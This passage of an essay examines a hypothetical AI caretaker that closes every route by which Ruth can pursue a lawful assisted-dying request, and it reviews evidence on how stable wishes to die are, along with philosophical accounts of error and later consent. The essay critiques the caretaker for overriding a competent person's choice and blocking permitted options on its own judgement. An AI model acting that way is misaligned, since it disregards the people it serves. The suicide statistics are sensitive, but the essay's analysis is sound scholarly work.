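Most importantly, a barrier closes one route and leaves a person's other choices open. Where assisted dying is lawful, a net under a bridge does not stop anyone from asking for it. Ruth's caretaker closes every route. It might reply that it has only put up many barriers, each acceptable on its own. But a single barrier is acceptable partly because it leaves the larger decision to the person. Similarly, a council may have the authority to close one road out of a town for safety without having the authority to close all of them.

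Some bridges are starting to use technology that falls between a barrier and a caretaker. *California's Solution to Its Deadliest Bridge* (Torres Rodríguez, 2026) reports that California plans to install a barrier and AI cameras that detect "unusual activity" at a bridge in San Diego. Unlike a barrier, the cameras single people out, but identifying someone who may need help does not require judging whether their wish to die is mistaken. A person who goes to talk to them can also learn things the cameras cannot detect.

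*Change in incidents of suicidal acts after intervention on a bridge* examines two measures on a South Korean bridge, a system for detecting unusual behaviour and a barrier. Interventions increased after the detection system was introduced, but the change in deaths was not statistically significant. After the barrier went up, deaths fell by 74 percent compared with the years before it, and staff needed to intervene with fewer people. The barrier, which required no judgement about individuals, had the clearer effect, but the study covered only 35 deaths, too few to show that detection does not help.

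A caretaker that controls every route to death would also lose the evidence that means restriction can provide. When someone turns away from a barrier and does not die by another route, their survival is at least weak evidence about their intentions, because other routes remained open. If Ruth is alive in two years because the caretaker has closed every route, nobody will be able to tell from her survival whether she still wants to die.

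## How stable requests to die are in old age, illness and assisted dying

Some researchers have asked people whether they want to die, then asked them again days, months or years later. Many of these people were old or seriously ill and answered calmly, and some had formally asked a doctor to end their lives. Their answers are better evidence about a request like Ruth's than studies of suicide attempts are, because they measure the wish itself. However, some of this evidence is about wishes to die rather than requests.

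### Older people living at home

The best figures for a general population come from Ireland. *The 'Wish to Die' in later life* (Briggs, Ward and Kenny, 2021) used interviews with 8,174 people aged 50 or over. About 3.5 percent (279 people) said that in the previous month they had felt they would rather be dead. Interviewers returned every two years. Of the people who first reported this wish in either of the first two rounds and were interviewed again two years later, 72 percent no longer reported it.

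The 72 percent leaves out people whom the study lost. In all, 454 people reported the wish for the first time in those two rounds, and 85 of them (19 percent) had dropped out by the next. Of the rest, 267 no longer had the wish and 102 still did:

- counting only people interviewed again: 267 ÷ 369 = 72 percent no longer had the wish
- if everyone who dropped out still had it: 267 ÷ 454 = 59 percent
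- if nobody who dropped out still had it: 352 ÷ 454 = 78 percent

Even on the least favourable assumption, most people no longer had the wish after two years. Of the 160 people in the first group whose wish had gone, however, a quarter reported it again in a later round. That leaves about 120 of the 222 people re-interviewed, or 54 percent, who lost the wish and did not report it again. The interviewers asked only about the previous month, so a person could have wanted to die for much of the two years between interviews and still have truthfully answered no.

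People whose wish to die went away had usually become less depressed and less lonely. The share who reported loneliness fell from 59 to 40 percent in this group, but only from 81 to 79 percent among people who still wanted to die. At the first interview, fewer than one in ten of those with a wish to die had received counselling and one in five took antidepressants, so many of these wishes probably passed without either. This gives some support to waiting, at least where a person's life can change in the meantime. Ruth lost her husband five months ago, and her loneliness may ease even though her illness will not.

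Briggs and colleagues meant their findings to inform a debate about assisted dying. In Trinity College Dublin's *‘Wish to die’ linked to loneliness and depression in older adults* (2021), one of them says that almost two-thirds of the people with a wish to die had a chronic illness and would meet the definition of terminal illness in a bill then before the Irish parliament. But only 15 percent of them died within six years, compared with 9 percent of everyone else, so most were a long way from death. Nobody had asked them whether they would request help to die. The study gives good reason to look after lonely and depressed older people, but it does not measure how often a dying patient's wish for such help would fade.

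A small group of older people want to die for a year or more, which Oude Voshaar and Marijnissen (2026) count as a persistent wish in *Understanding death wishes in later life*. They cite a Dutch survey in which 1.25 percent of 21,294 people over 55 without severe illness had such a wish. The Irish results give a similar figure of about 1 percent (28 percent of 3.5 percent). Depression does not explain all of these wishes. In one set of interviews that the review describes, only three of 31 older Dutch people who wanted to die had a history of recurrent depression. Oude Voshaar and Marijnissen still regard many death wishes as reversible, because they often change with a person's health, relationships and sense of purpose.

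### The last weeks of life

*Desire for death in the terminally ill* (1995), an early study by Chochinov and colleagues, is often cited as evidence that dying patients' wish to die is transient. The researchers interviewed 200 terminally ill people in hospital. Of these, 44.5 percent had occasionally wished that death would come soon, but only 17 people had a serious and pervasive desire to die. Two weeks later the researchers could interview only six of the 17 again, and the desire had decreased in four.

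Six people are too few to support a general claim. The true proportion whose desire decreases could plausibly be anywhere from about 22 to 96 percent, and a desire that has decreased may still be strong. The study is better evidence of a link between depression and the desire to die. Ten of the 17 patients with a serious desire to die were depressed, compared with only 8 percent of the other patients. Seven of the 17 had no depressive diagnosis.

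In a later study by the same research group, *Will to live in the terminally ill* (1999), Chochinov, Tataryn and colleagues asked 168 cancer patients in palliative care to mark the strength of their will to live on a 100-millimetre line twice a day. Ratings typically changed by less than 10 millimetres, whether they were taken 12 hours or 30 days apart. But patients' largest changes averaged 33 millimetres over 12 hours and 68 over 30 days.

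These results are consistent because a patient who stayed the average 22 days gave about 44 ratings, and one terrible night was enough to make the maximum swing large. Most patients were steady most of the time but had at least one big swing. Anyone about to act on a request needs to know about these swings, since the patient might have asked on the worst night, but the swings don't show that the patient's usual view is unreliable. Only 29 percent of the patients admitted during the study took part, and people too ill or confused to answer may have fluctuated more.

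In a further analysis of these patients, reported by Psychiatric News, Chochinov and Tataryn sorted people by how their will to live developed during their stay:

| Will to live | Number of patients |
|---|---|
| High throughout | 95 |
| Moderate throughout | 19 |
| Low throughout | 5 |
| Fell | 29 |
| Rose | 16 |

Almost three-quarters of the people studied kept roughly the same will to live. Among those who changed, nearly twice as many lost their will to live as gained it. The caretaker's argument depends on people becoming more willing to live as time passes, but in a hospice the opposite may be true.

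The five patients whose will to live stayed low had the worst anxiety and breathlessness and were the least likely to live with a partner. Chochinov and Tataryn suggest treating the anxiety and improving support, which would be worth trying with Ruth too. But a caretaker could not dismiss these patients' low will to live as a passing mood, although nobody reported whether they also wanted to die.

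Wishes to die often begin with an identifiable event. Ohnsorge, Rehmann-Sutter and colleagues (2019), in *Wishes to die at the end of life and subjective experience*, studied 62 palliative patients through 248 interviews with them, their relatives and their care staff. For people with heart or lung failure, the trigger was usually an acute crisis, and for frail older people it was a move into a care home or the loss of an important relationship or ability. A crisis of breathlessness may be over in a week, whereas a move into a care home is usually permanent. The trigger may therefore help predict how long a wish will last, though the study did not test this.

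### Changing one's mind over a few months

The most direct evidence on how dying people's views of assisted dying change is from the United States. In *Attitudes and Desires Related to Euthanasia and Physician-Assisted Suicide*, Emanuel, Fairclough and Emanuel (2000) interviewed 988 people whose doctors expected them to live for six months or less, then interviewed the survivors again two to six months later. Of 71 people who had seriously considered asking a doctor to help them die, 35 were still considering it at the second interview and 36 were not. Another 29 had begun to consider it.

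The overall share hardly moved:

- first interview: 71 of 620 people = 11.5 percent
- second interview: 35 + 29 = 64 of 620 people = 10.3 percent

Half of the people interested in assisted dying had dropped the idea and about as many others had taken it up, so comparing only the totals would have made opinions look stable.

Half may be too high or too low, because only 71 of the 100 people who had considered assisted dying at the first interview were in the second count. The other 29 had died or gave no usable answer. If all 29 stayed interested, the total who did so was 64 of the 100, and if none did, it was 35.

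Emanuel and colleagues conclude that patients with depressive symptoms were more likely to change their minds about assisted dying. Specifically, their analysis found that these patients, like those who were short of breath, were more likely to start considering it. The analysis gives no reason to expect that a depressed person who already wants to die will soon stop.

Changes in the other direction also weaken the case for trusting someone's earlier wish to live. After 256 of the patients had died, the researchers interviewed their caregivers and identified three patients who had been especially determined to end their lives. One had an assisted death, one survived a suicide attempt, and one repeatedly asked for help that her family and doctors refused. None of the three had been considering assisted dying at the first interview. If the caretaker sets Ruth's present wish aside because people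 change their minds, it cannot also treat how glad she was to be alive in her twenties as settled.

Emanuel and colleagues recommend that doctors not treat a request as a settled view, and they see value in a waiting period. This is sensible, but the changes they measured were mostly in patients' private thoughts. At the first interview, only 3 percent had discussed assisted dying for themselves with anyone.

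### Wishes written down in advance

People who have put their wishes in writing seem much more consistent. In the Netherlands, a person can write an advance euthanasia directive, which says when they would want a doctor to end their life. *From Advance Euthanasia Directive to Euthanasia* (2016) used interviews with relatives and others close to older people who had died. It found that 87 percent of the older people with a directive still wanted the possibility of euthanasia three months before death.

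This is compatible with the American finding that half of patients changed their minds. People who write a directive have usually thought about the matter, while many patients who told an interviewer they had considered assisted dying may have done so only briefly. The Dutch figure also relies on what others remembered after the death, and a relative who knew about the directive may have assumed the person still meant it.

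The wish that stayed stable was mostly conditional. Only 47 percent of the people with a directive went on to ask for euthanasia, and 16 percent died by it. The researchers suggest that writing a directive may meet a need for reassurance that euthanasia will be available, and someone can want that reassurance for twenty years without ever wanting to die.

People can also change their minds without changing their written directives. Ekkel, Depla and colleagues followed nine people with Huntington's, an inherited and fatal brain disease, for up to three years (*Patient perspectives on advance euthanasia directives in Huntington's disease*, 2022). All had written a directive or were thinking about it, and nobody altered theirs during the study. One man had said he would end his life once he needed help with washing. By his last interview a carer was coming three times a week, and he liked it.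 "I have completely turned around," he said, but he did not mention changing his directive.

Other participants feared instead that when the time came they would keep putting euthanasia off. One woman thought it was good for her to see sicker patients regularly, as a reminder of what she did not want. She expected to become more attached to life and saw that as a risk to guard against, so she would have learned nothing new from a forecast that her wish for euthanasia would weaken.

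### How many people withdraw a request

Formal requests come closest to Ruth's situation. Health Canada's *Sixth Annual Report on Medical Assistance in Dying in Canada* (2025) covers 22,535 requests that reached an outcome in 2024. The person withdrew the request in 692 cases (3 percent), had an assisted death in 16,499, died of another cause first in 4,017, and was found ineligible in 1,327.

The proportion was far higher in a Dutch study of young people with psychiatric disorders. *Requests for Medical Assistance in Dying by Young Dutch People* (Schweren, Rasing and colleagues, 2025) examined 397 applications that 353 people under 24 made to a national euthanasia centre between 2012 and 2021. The applicants withdrew 47 percent of the applications and the centre rejected 45 percent. Twelve (3 percent) ended in an assisted death, and 17 (4 percent) ended when the applicant died by suicide.

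| Requests | Withdrawn | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Canada 2024, all | 692 of 22,535 | 3% |
| Canada, natural death foreseeable | 402 of 20,399 | 2% |
| Canada, natural death not foreseeable | 116 of 1,233 | 9% |
| Canada, not yet assessed for either group | 174 of 903 | 19% |
| Dutch psychiatric applicants under 24, all | 188 of 397 | 47% |
| Dutch applicants, leaving out unfinished applications | 87 of 296 | 29% |

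Much of the roughly fifteenfold difference between dying Canadians and young Dutch psychiatric patients is due to factors other than how stable their wishes to die are.

The measured withdrawal rate depends partly on the stage at which counting starts. More than half of the Dutch withdrawals (101 of 188) came before the application was complete. In Canada, practitioners may not report a request if they never begin a formal assessment, so the figures probably miss many people who ask once and then change their minds. Withdrawals become rarer as the process goes on. Only 68 Canadians withdrew immediately before the procedure, about 0.4 percent of those who got that far.

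The Dutch applicants also had much more time to change their minds. Many Canadian applicants are within weeks of death, whereas the 12 young people who had an assisted death had waited a median of 41 months since first applying. Suppose that in both countries 1 percent of applicants withdrew each month. The share who had withdrawn after *n* months would be 1 − 0.99ⁿ:

- after 1 month: 1 percent
- after 41 months: 34 percent

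In this invented example the wishes are equally stable, and the length of the process alone makes one group look far more changeable.

People who withdraw a request may also still want to die. Among Canadians who withdrew, 46 percent had accepted another way of relieving their suffering and 28 percent had decided against assisted dying after learning more about it. But 8 percent withdrew at least partly because people who mattered to them did not support it, and a few found the consultations or transfers too much trouble. Schweren and colleagues do not know why the Dutch applicants withdrew. Some may have found a treatment that helped, and others may have been unable to manage the paperwork. Thirty-nine of the 353 applied more than once, so at least some returned after an earlier application had ended.

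Pressure can also keep people from withdrawing a request to die. *Physician-assisted suicide* (Hicks, 2006), a review critical of legalisation, describes a Dutch man with a progressive nerve disease who kept postponing his euthanasia. He wept when a doctor asked if he was sure, and his wife answered for him. In Oregon, a woman told her supporters that she felt they were ganging up on her and that she wanted more time. These cases show that people who never withdraw a request are not always sure of it, but Hicks picked them to illustrate a danger, so they can't show how common such pressure is.

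Some Canadians may have changed their minds without telling anyone. Of the people who died of another cause, 1,661 had never chosen a date for the procedure. Counting all of them as withdrawals would raise the share of requests withdrawn from 3 to 10 percent. The higher figure is surely too high, because some of them would have gone ahead if they had lived longer.

The evidence has an even larger gap for people who did have an assisted death. Their wish lasted until they died, but nobody can know whether it would have lasted another two years. The caretaker's prediction about Ruth concerns people who ask to die and are made to wait, so the most useful evidence would come from people whose requests doctors refused, but there is very little of it. Schweren and colleagues cite preliminary findings that the wish to die and poor well-being often continue after a refusal, but their own study could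 not reliably trace what happened to anyone after an application closed. No result from people who had formally asked to die comes close to supporting the invented figure of nine in ten.

### Why people stop asking

Little can be learned from the fact that a patient has stopped asking for euthanasia. *Death wishes and explicit requests for euthanasia in a palliative care hospital* (Guirimand, Dubois and colleagues, 2014) reports that the notes on 2,157 patients at a hospital in Paris recorded 61 who had asked for euthanasia, which French law prohibited. Only six asked repeatedly, but many of the others had little time or reason to ask again, because half of the 61 left the hospital or died within a week of their last request.

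The six who did ask repeatedly had very different experiences:

- A woman with breast cancer became less sad after antidepressants and intensive support. A week before she died, she complained that she was sleeping too much.
- A man who was terrified of suffocating asked instead for continuous sedation until his death.
- Another man stopped as stronger sedation made him sleepy.
- A woman of 95 stopped as she grew weaker and less conscious.
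- A former dancer of 84, who could not bear what illness had done to his body, went on asking until he died.
- A woman of 84 stopped once the staff agreed to transfer her to Belgium, where euthanasia was legal. Her symptoms disappeared and she never raised the subject again.

Going by the number of requests alone, five of these six people would count as having stopped asking to die. But only the woman with breast cancer clearly came to feel better through treatment, and two of the others had become too drowsy or weak to keep asking.

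The promise of euthanasia seems to have ended the requests of the woman whose transfer was agreed, which raises a difficulty for Ruth's caretaker. Health Canada also suggests that approval can relieve seriously ill people's distress and give them a sense of control, even if they are unsure whether they will use it, and that this may be why so many never choose a date. In a Belgian study of 100 psychiatric patients who had asked for euthanasia (Thienpont and colleagues, 2015), some postponed or withdrew their requests after doctors had accepted them.

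If having the option calms some people, the caretaker cannot predict how long Ruth's wish to die will last without considering whether it will agree to her request. Her wish might pass sooner if the caretaker agreed than if it refused. A caretaker that refuses everyone would never find this out, because it would have records only of people it had refused.

Agreeing to a request to die can also do harm. Hicks describes a 72-year-old man with severe lung disease who asked his doctor to put him out of his misery. The doctor refused and promised to keep trying to help him. "Thank God," the man replied. "I thought everyone had given up on me." Agreement might have confirmed that fear. Nobody has tested how common either reaction is, and a helper would have to learn from Ruth what she hopes to hear.

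### The dispute over young psychiatric patients

Doctors in the Netherlands disagree about how much such evidence should count when the patient is young. Dutch law permits euthanasia from the age of 12 for unbearable and hopeless suffering, including suffering from a psychiatric disorder. Undark's *The Pursuit of Death on Psychiatric Grounds* (2025) reports 895 requests on psychiatric grounds from people of all ages in 2023. According to Schweren and colleagues, 138 people had an assisted death on those grounds that year.

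In 2026 six professors of child and adolescent psychiatry urged colleagues to hold off on granting requests to die until patients are around 25. According to DutchNews' *Child psychiatrists urge pause on some euthanasia for under-25s* (2026), they call this a "not now" approach and do not want a fixed age limit. They argue that the brain is still developing, that peers and social media easily influence young people, and that a condition that seems hopeless at 20 may respond to treatment later. They want doctors to keep discussing the wish to die with the patient throughout.

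Kit Vanmechelen, a psychiatrist who has carried out euthanasia for young people, fears that colleagues will hide behind this advice and that more people under 25 will die by suicide as a result. Marcel Mennen, whose daughter died by suicide at 31, chairs a foundation that supports people seeking euthanasia for psychiatric reasons. He calls the proposal paternalistic and points out that a 22-year-old may already have suffered severely for a decade.

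The Dutch application figures do not settle this. Applicants withdrew 47 percent of applications, which critics of euthanasia for young people could cite, but nobody knows how many of those applicants stopped wanting to die. During the process, 17 of the 353 applicants died by suicide, a very high proportion that Vanmechelen could cite. But most applicants did not die by suicide while their applications were open, and the study cannot show whether faster approval would have prevented any of the 17 deaths, or whether those people would have recovered had they lived.

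Mennen's point about long suffering has some support. The 12 young people who had an assisted death had first received mental health treatment at a median age of nine, and 11 of them had attempted suicide before applying, so these were not sudden crises. Schweren and colleagues also cite interviews in which patients described their lasting wish to die as stable and considered, and their suicidal episodes as a loss of control. For these patients, the lasting wish could remain after an episode ended.

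The existing process is slow. The average applicant was almost 21, and those who had an assisted death waited an average of 46 months after first applying. Someone who applied at the average age and waited that long would be nearly 25, so being told to come back at 25 might add little delay, though a 17-year-old would have to wait eight years. It could also change what those years are like. An applicant under assessment knows that doctors may approve the request, while one told to come back at 25 may feel that nobody is considering it.

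Few people under 25 have had euthanasia for psychiatric suffering in recent years: eight in 2023, 13 in 2024 and seven in 2025. These figures show no steady rise, although Psychiatric Times' *Psychiatric Euthanasia in the Netherlands* (2026) describes a surge among young adults. Applications did increase, from 10 in 2012 to 74 in 2020. In 2025 the Dutch parliament rejected two motions for a three-year moratorium on euthanasia for psychiatric patients under 30, after medical organisations warned that a strict age limit would close off conversation with vulnerable patients. The Dutch psychiatric association was revising its guideline when the professors published their proposal, which four members of the guideline's working group had signed.

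Canada has argued over whether to allow assisted dying for mental illness. *Debating Euthanasia and Physician-Assisted Death in People with Psychiatric Disorders* describes a temporary exclusion of mental illness that was due to end in March 2023, but Parliament later extended it to March 2027. Nobody in Canada's 2024 figures could therefore have qualified because of a mental illness alone. The 3 percent withdrawal rate comes overwhelmingly from people close to a natural death, so neither side can use it to predict how often psychiatric patients would change their minds.

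## Whether a change of mind shows that the earlier wish was an error

Suppose the caretaker's forecast is right, and in two years Ruth no longer wants to die. Her present wish would then be transient, but it would be a mistake only if something was wrong with it while she had it. It could be mistaken in at least four ways, and each needs its own evidence.

### Four things "error" can mean

| Kind of error | Example | What would show it |
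|---|---|---|
| False belief about one's prospects | Ruth thinks nothing more can relieve her pain, but an available treatment would | Medical facts that already hold when she asks |
| Wrong forecast of one's feelings | She expects never to enjoy anything again, and within a year she does | Her own forecast, compared with how she later feels |
| Judgement distorted by depression or pain | She cannot bring to mind anything she has ever enjoyed | How she reasons now, and what she makes of that reasoning once she has some relief |
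| Departure from settled values | She has always put her sister first, and has not thought about her at all | What she has said and done over many years, and whether she still stands by it |

The reason for a change of mind is better evidence about whether the earlier wish was an error than the change itself. If Ruth drops her request to die as soon as a doctor corrects her false belief about treatment, that is good evidence that the wish depended on the mistake. If the wish instead fades over two years because she has made a friend, we can't infer from this what she believed when she asked.

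Transience comes closest to showing one kind of error, a wrong forecast of how the person will feel. In the story, nine in ten people like Ruth no longer want to die after two years. If she thinks she has almost no chance of feeling better, she is badly wrong about the odds. But if she accepts the forecast and still thinks the wait would be too painful, she hasn't misjudged the odds, even though her wish is just as transient. The caretaker has to ask what she expects to find out which is true.

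Distorted judgement is harder to identify. Suppose a better painkiller ends Ruth's wish to die within a day. Pain may have been clouding her thinking, or it may have given her a clear reason to want to die, which the painkiller removed. She needed the painkiller in either case, and her recovery doesn't show which explanation is right. The caretaker could try to find out by asking Ruth, on a comfortable day, what she thinks of the reasoning she gave when she was in pain.

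A short-lived wish to die can come from settled values. A woman who has prized her independence all her life may want to die only during the four months when she can't dress herself. A wish can also last without coming from the person's values, as when loneliness leaves someone wanting to die for a decade while they care about their family as much as ever.

### Passing wishes and lasting mistakes

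Grief passes without having been a mistake, and a delusion can last for decades without becoming true.

The will to live also fluctuates. If the earlier of two conflicting attitudes is always the mistaken one, then the hospice patients whose will to live fell had been wrong to want to live.

Treating a change of mind as proof that the earlier wish was an error gives absurd results for Marta, whose wish to die returns for two hours every week. Her wish to die would be an error because it ends after each episode, but so would her wish to live, because it ends when the next episode begins. Over ten years, she would be mistaken nearly all the time, whatever she wanted.

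A recent, sudden wish to die is still a good reason to look for an error, because someone who has wanted to die only since hearing bad news this morning has had little time to check their beliefs or imagine their life a year from now.

### Brandt's comparison of futures

Brandt argues in *The Morality and Rationality of Suicide* that ending one's life can be rational, but that depression can distort the decision. His test, which compares a shorter future with longer ones, could detect all four errors. He counts the desires a person will have later as well as those they have now, so a forecast that Ruth will want to live is relevant to whether her choice is rational, but doesn't settle it.

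Depression can distort the comparison by making good outcomes seem unlikely, or by dulling the person's sense of what a good year would be worth. Take Owen, who wants to die on the evening his business fails. Nobody can really put a score on a year of life, but invented scores show where the distortion enters. Suppose the next two years will be hard (−2 each) and the eight after that will be either good (+3 each) or just as hard. If *p* is the chance of the good years:

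- value of the ten years = −4 + 24*p* − 16(1 − *p*) = 40*p* − 20

If the true chance is 80 percent, the total is +12. If despair makes Owen put it at 20 percent, he gets −12. If he has the chance right but cannot imagine a good year being worth anything, he gets −7.2. His arithmetic is correct each time, so he may seem rational to himself and to anyone who checks only his logic. Brandt thought many suicides after a loss of wealth or status were of this kind, seemingly reasonable but shortsighted.

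Brandt allows intervention when a decision to die is clearly irrational, but he also holds that there is an obligation to assist someone whose decision is rational. A caretaker that used his account of depression to refuse Ruth would also have to accept an obligation to assist her if it looked for distortion in her judgment and found none.

Brandt compares longer lives with shorter ones, so Ruth can judge whether she wants two more years like the last one without knowing what being dead is like. Some philosophers doubt that anyone can make this comparison without that knowledge. A better objection is that people in grief or hardship concentrate on ending their present suffering and hardly consider the future they would lose. This fits Owen well, but it may or may not fit Ruth, who says she has thought about her request for a long time.

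A future can also be worth having for reasons other than enjoyment. *Matters of life and death*, a set of lecture notes by the philosopher Peter Carruthers, points out that a person's projects can give them reason to go on living even when life offers little satisfaction. His example is someone who wants to leave a large inheritance to their descendants. If the caretaker asked Ruth only about her pain, they might both miss reasons like this.

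Uncertainty gives a further reason to go on living. Burri, in *The option value of life*, borrows a method from investment analysis to argue that staying alive often has value because it keeps choices open, even for someone whose prospects look poor. Apply Owen's scores to Ruth, and suppose she could renew her request after two years. She would no longer have to count eight hard years as the price of waiting:

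- value of waiting = −4 + 24*p*

With the option to die later, waiting is worthwhile if the chance of good years is better than one in six, rather than one in two. This is a strong argument to put to Ruth, and it does not require telling her she is wrong about anything. But it works only if the caretaker would be willing to grant the request later, because a permanent refusal would remove the option that made waiting attractive.

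### An objection that does not depend on error

The philosopher David Velleman (1992) opposes a right to die on grounds that would hold even if nobody's wish to die were mistaken. According to *Making Suicide an Option* (2009), a philosophy blog post, he thinks a new option can leave people worse off even if they turn it down. For example, if a friend invites someone to dinner when she wants a quiet evening at home, she can stay in only by refusing the invitation. Similarly, a right to die turns staying alive, which had needed no explanation, into a choice that other people may expect reasons for.

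Supporters of a right to die often appeal to autonomy. In *Against the Right to Die*, Velleman replies that respecting people's autonomy, in the Kantian sense, involves more than giving them effective options.

*An Institutional Right to Die Neither Coercive Nor Immoral* answers Velleman with the case of Brittany Maynard, a 29-year-old with untreatable brain cancer who chose an assisted death in Oregon. She wrote that having the choice had given her "a sense of peace" at a frightening time. Her experience shows that the option can be a comfort, but other people may still feel burdened by it, as Velleman describes. The Dutch man who kept postponing his euthanasia may well have been one of them.

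Velleman's argument is mainly about whether a society should create the option to die. Ruth already has that option under her country's law, and she raised the subject herself. But his concern also applies to a caretaker that decides to wait and see. If the caretaker asked her every morning whether she still wanted to die, she would have to justify being alive every day.

### Weighing Ruth now against Ruth later

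Ruth may have made none of the four errors and still want something different in two years. Philosophers disagree about whether a rational person should go by her present desires or give her future desires equal weight.

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes a compromise for decisions that may change what a person values. He had spent a long time deciding whether to adopt a child, knowing that becoming a parent might change his own values. He suggests treating a person as a collective of past, present and future selves, and choosing by a weighted average of what those selves value.

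With only two selves, and weights that add up to 1, the value of an option is:

- (weight of present self × its value to her) + (weight of later self × its value to her)

Suppose Ruth now rates living on at −10, that in two years she would rate it at +6, and that both rate dying now at 0. Then living on is worth:

- with equal weights: 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 6 = −2
- with 30 percent of the weight on the present self: 0.3 × (−10) + 0.7 × 6 = +1.2

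The answer changes when the present self has 37.5 percent of the weight. The forecast is the same in both sums, so the caretaker could be completely right about how Ruth will feel and still not know what to do. Neither self has to be mistaken. Calling Ruth's present wish an error would in effect give it zero weight, but averaging only makes sense if each self's values deserve some weight.

The comparison should also include more than two of Ruth's selves. If her wish to die lasts another 20 months, she will agree with her present self for most of the next two years. If she then lives for many more years, those years would count against that wish. Her younger self, who was glad to be alive, might also deserve some weight.

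A deeper difficulty is that the later Ruth will exist only if the present Ruth lives. Counting her later approval as a reason to refuse the request is a little like arguing that a couple must have a child because the child would be glad to exist. One can reply that Ruth already exists, and that losing a future she would have valued is a large part of what makes death bad for her. That seems right to many people, and it is a good reason for Ruth to take her later self seriously. It is less clear that it entitles someone else to decide how much her future should count against her present. Pettigrew's method is for a person making a decision about her own life, and setting those weights is part of that decision.

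### The appeal to later approval

People who defend compulsory treatment often argue that patients who refuse hospital while they are ill may recover and be grateful that somebody overruled them. Such later approval is known as retrospective endorsement. The psychiatrist Alan Stone called this argument the "thank you" theory, according to *Patients' Revisions of Their Beliefs About the Need for Hospitalization* (Gardner, Lidz and colleagues, 1999).

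The fullest philosophical version is in Rosemary Carter's *Justifying Paternalism* (1977), which tried to justify interference through the person's actual consent. According to her critic Van De Veer, in *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent* (1979), the person can consent before or after the interference. Afterwards, it is enough that they would consent if asked or given a relevant piece of information. So the caretaker might not need to hear Ruth say thank you, as long as she would say it if asked.

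Chwang (2009), in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, argues that a person can consent to an act after it has happened, provided we do not confuse consent with gratitude. Suppose a prankster throws your bag into a river just after a poisonous scorpion has crawled inside. You can be glad the bag is gone and still demand that the prankster pay for it. To consent afterwards, in Chwang's sense, is to stop minding what the other person did and give up any claim against them. By this standard, Ruth could one day be happy to be alive without ever consenting to what the caretaker did.

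Being glad later to be alive is also poor evidence that the earlier wish to die was a mistake. A woman whose family pressures her into having a child may come to love the child so much that she cannot wish things had gone differently. It does not follow that she was wrong to want no children, or that her family was right to pressure her. People become attached to the lives they have, so if Ruth lives and makes new friends, she will have reasons to be glad she lived, but she did not have those reasons when she asked to die.

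A person may die before giving the expected consent, which invites the complaint that a bolt of lightning could make an intervention wrong. Chwang replies that earlier consent can go wrong in a similar way, as when a surgeon relies on a forged consent form. We excuse the surgeon because she had good reason to believe the patient agreed, and Chwang thinks we should also excuse someone who reasonably expects later consent. This is a fair answer to the complaint, but it makes the caretaker's case depend on how reasonable the expectation is, and therefore on the quality of the evidence about what people say later.

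Evidence of later approval tends to come from people who did well. *Spontaneous intracerebral hemorrhage* reports on patients who had surgery for bleeding in the brain and might not have been able to consent beforehand. All 27 patients who could answer for themselves approved afterwards, compared with 25 of the 31 for whom a relative or other representative answered. Asking only the patients would have made approval look unanimous. Similarly, after a suicide attempt, people who still wish they had died may be harder to trace and less willing to talk, and some will have died by suicide.

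An intervention can also produce the approval that is supposed to justify it. Van De Veer notes that Carter's paper included a brainwashing example. Chwang generally argues that whatever invalidates later consent would also invalidate earlier consent. This works well for brainwashing, since nobody should ever accept consent obtained that way. Ordinary treatment is a harder case because a drug that lifts someone's depression changes what they think of the treatment, perhaps by restoring their judgement or perhaps only by making everything look better.

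Later approval may also be unnecessary to justify interference. In *Weak Paternalism*, an extract on the Victorian Web from his work on John Stuart Mill, the philosopher C. L. Ten considers a passer-by who stops someone from crossing an unsafe bridge. Ten argues that if the person later condemns the interference, any further interference is wrong, but the first is not made wrong as long as nobody knew they would object. It was justified because the person did not know the bridge was unsafe. Gardner and colleagues quote the philosopher Alan Wertheimer's more modest claim that if a reasonable number of patients later approve, we may have been right not to give their earlier refusals too much weight. On both views, later approval is at most a clue that something was wrong with the refusal.

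### How survivors feel about having survived

Many people who survive a suicide attempt are glad to be alive almost at once, and prevention campaigns often feature them, but they were a minority in the best-known study. That study, *Suicide Attempters' Reaction to Survival as a Risk Factor for Eventual Suicide* (Henriques et al., 2005), used interviews with 393 people admitted to a Philadelphia hospital after an attempt in the early 1970s. Interviewers approached them within one or two days of admission, and researchers followed them for 5 to 10 years.

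| Reaction to surviving | People | Later died by suicide |
|---|---|---|
| Glad to be alive | 140 (36%) | 12 of 308 (4%), together with the ambivalent group |
| Ambivalent | 168 (43%) | counted with the group above |
| Wished they had died | 85 (22%) | 8 of 85 (9%) |

Survivors who wished they had died later died by suicide at about 2.6 times the rate of other survivors. Because there were only 20 suicides, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from just over 1 to about 6. Clinicians can easily ask survivors whether they wish they had died, and those who do need particular care.

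These figures can be reported in ways that give very different impressions. Almost four in five survivors did not say they wished they had died, but almost two in three did not say they were glad to be alive. Both groups include the survivors who were ambivalent, and it would be a mistake to count them as endorsing their survival. In a later study of 922 people who came to hospital after a suicide attempt, those who felt ambivalent about surviving had nearly three times the odds of another attempt within six months, about the same as those who wished they were dead.

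More than 90 percent of the people who wished they had died did not die by suicide during the follow-up. That is a good reason not to give up on someone who regrets surviving. But the interviewers recorded this reaction just after the attempt, and the study does not report how anyone, including the 77 who lived, felt about surviving years later. Some of those 77 may have become very glad to be alive, as Ruth did.

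### How involuntary patients judge it later

Researchers have asked many more people about compulsory psychiatric treatment than about being stopped from suicide. Gardner and colleagues interviewed 433 patients within two days of their admission to hospitals in Pennsylvania and Virginia, and interviewed 270 of them again about a month after they went home. Of the 64 who had first said that they did not need to be in hospital, 33 (52 percent) later said that they had needed it. Only 9 of the 198 who had first said that they needed to be there later said that they had not.

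This supports Stone's theory, but less strongly for the patients who matter most to it. Among those who were admitted involuntarily and had said they didn't need to be in the hospital, 61 percent still said so afterwards. Patients who felt coerced were also less likely to change their minds (20 of 45) than those who did not (13 of 18).

The researchers considered whether patients had simply become more cheerful about everything. If so, the patients should also have remembered the admission as fairer and less coercive, but they did not. Their change of view was therefore probably about the need for hospital, which is some evidence against the worry that treatment merely makes people answer more positively. The patients also showed little sign of gratitude. Many seem to have concluded that they had needed help and that people had treated them badly while giving it. In Chwang's terms, they may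 have approved of the result without consenting to what was done.

Results from Europe vary a good deal with the time and place of the question:

| Involuntary patients | When researchers asked | Share who thought the admission right |
|---|---|---|
| Ten European countries | 3 months after admission | 63% |
| England | 1 year after admission | 40% |
| London, patients who had regained the capacity to decide | within about a month | 83% |
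| London, patients who had not | within about a month | 41% |

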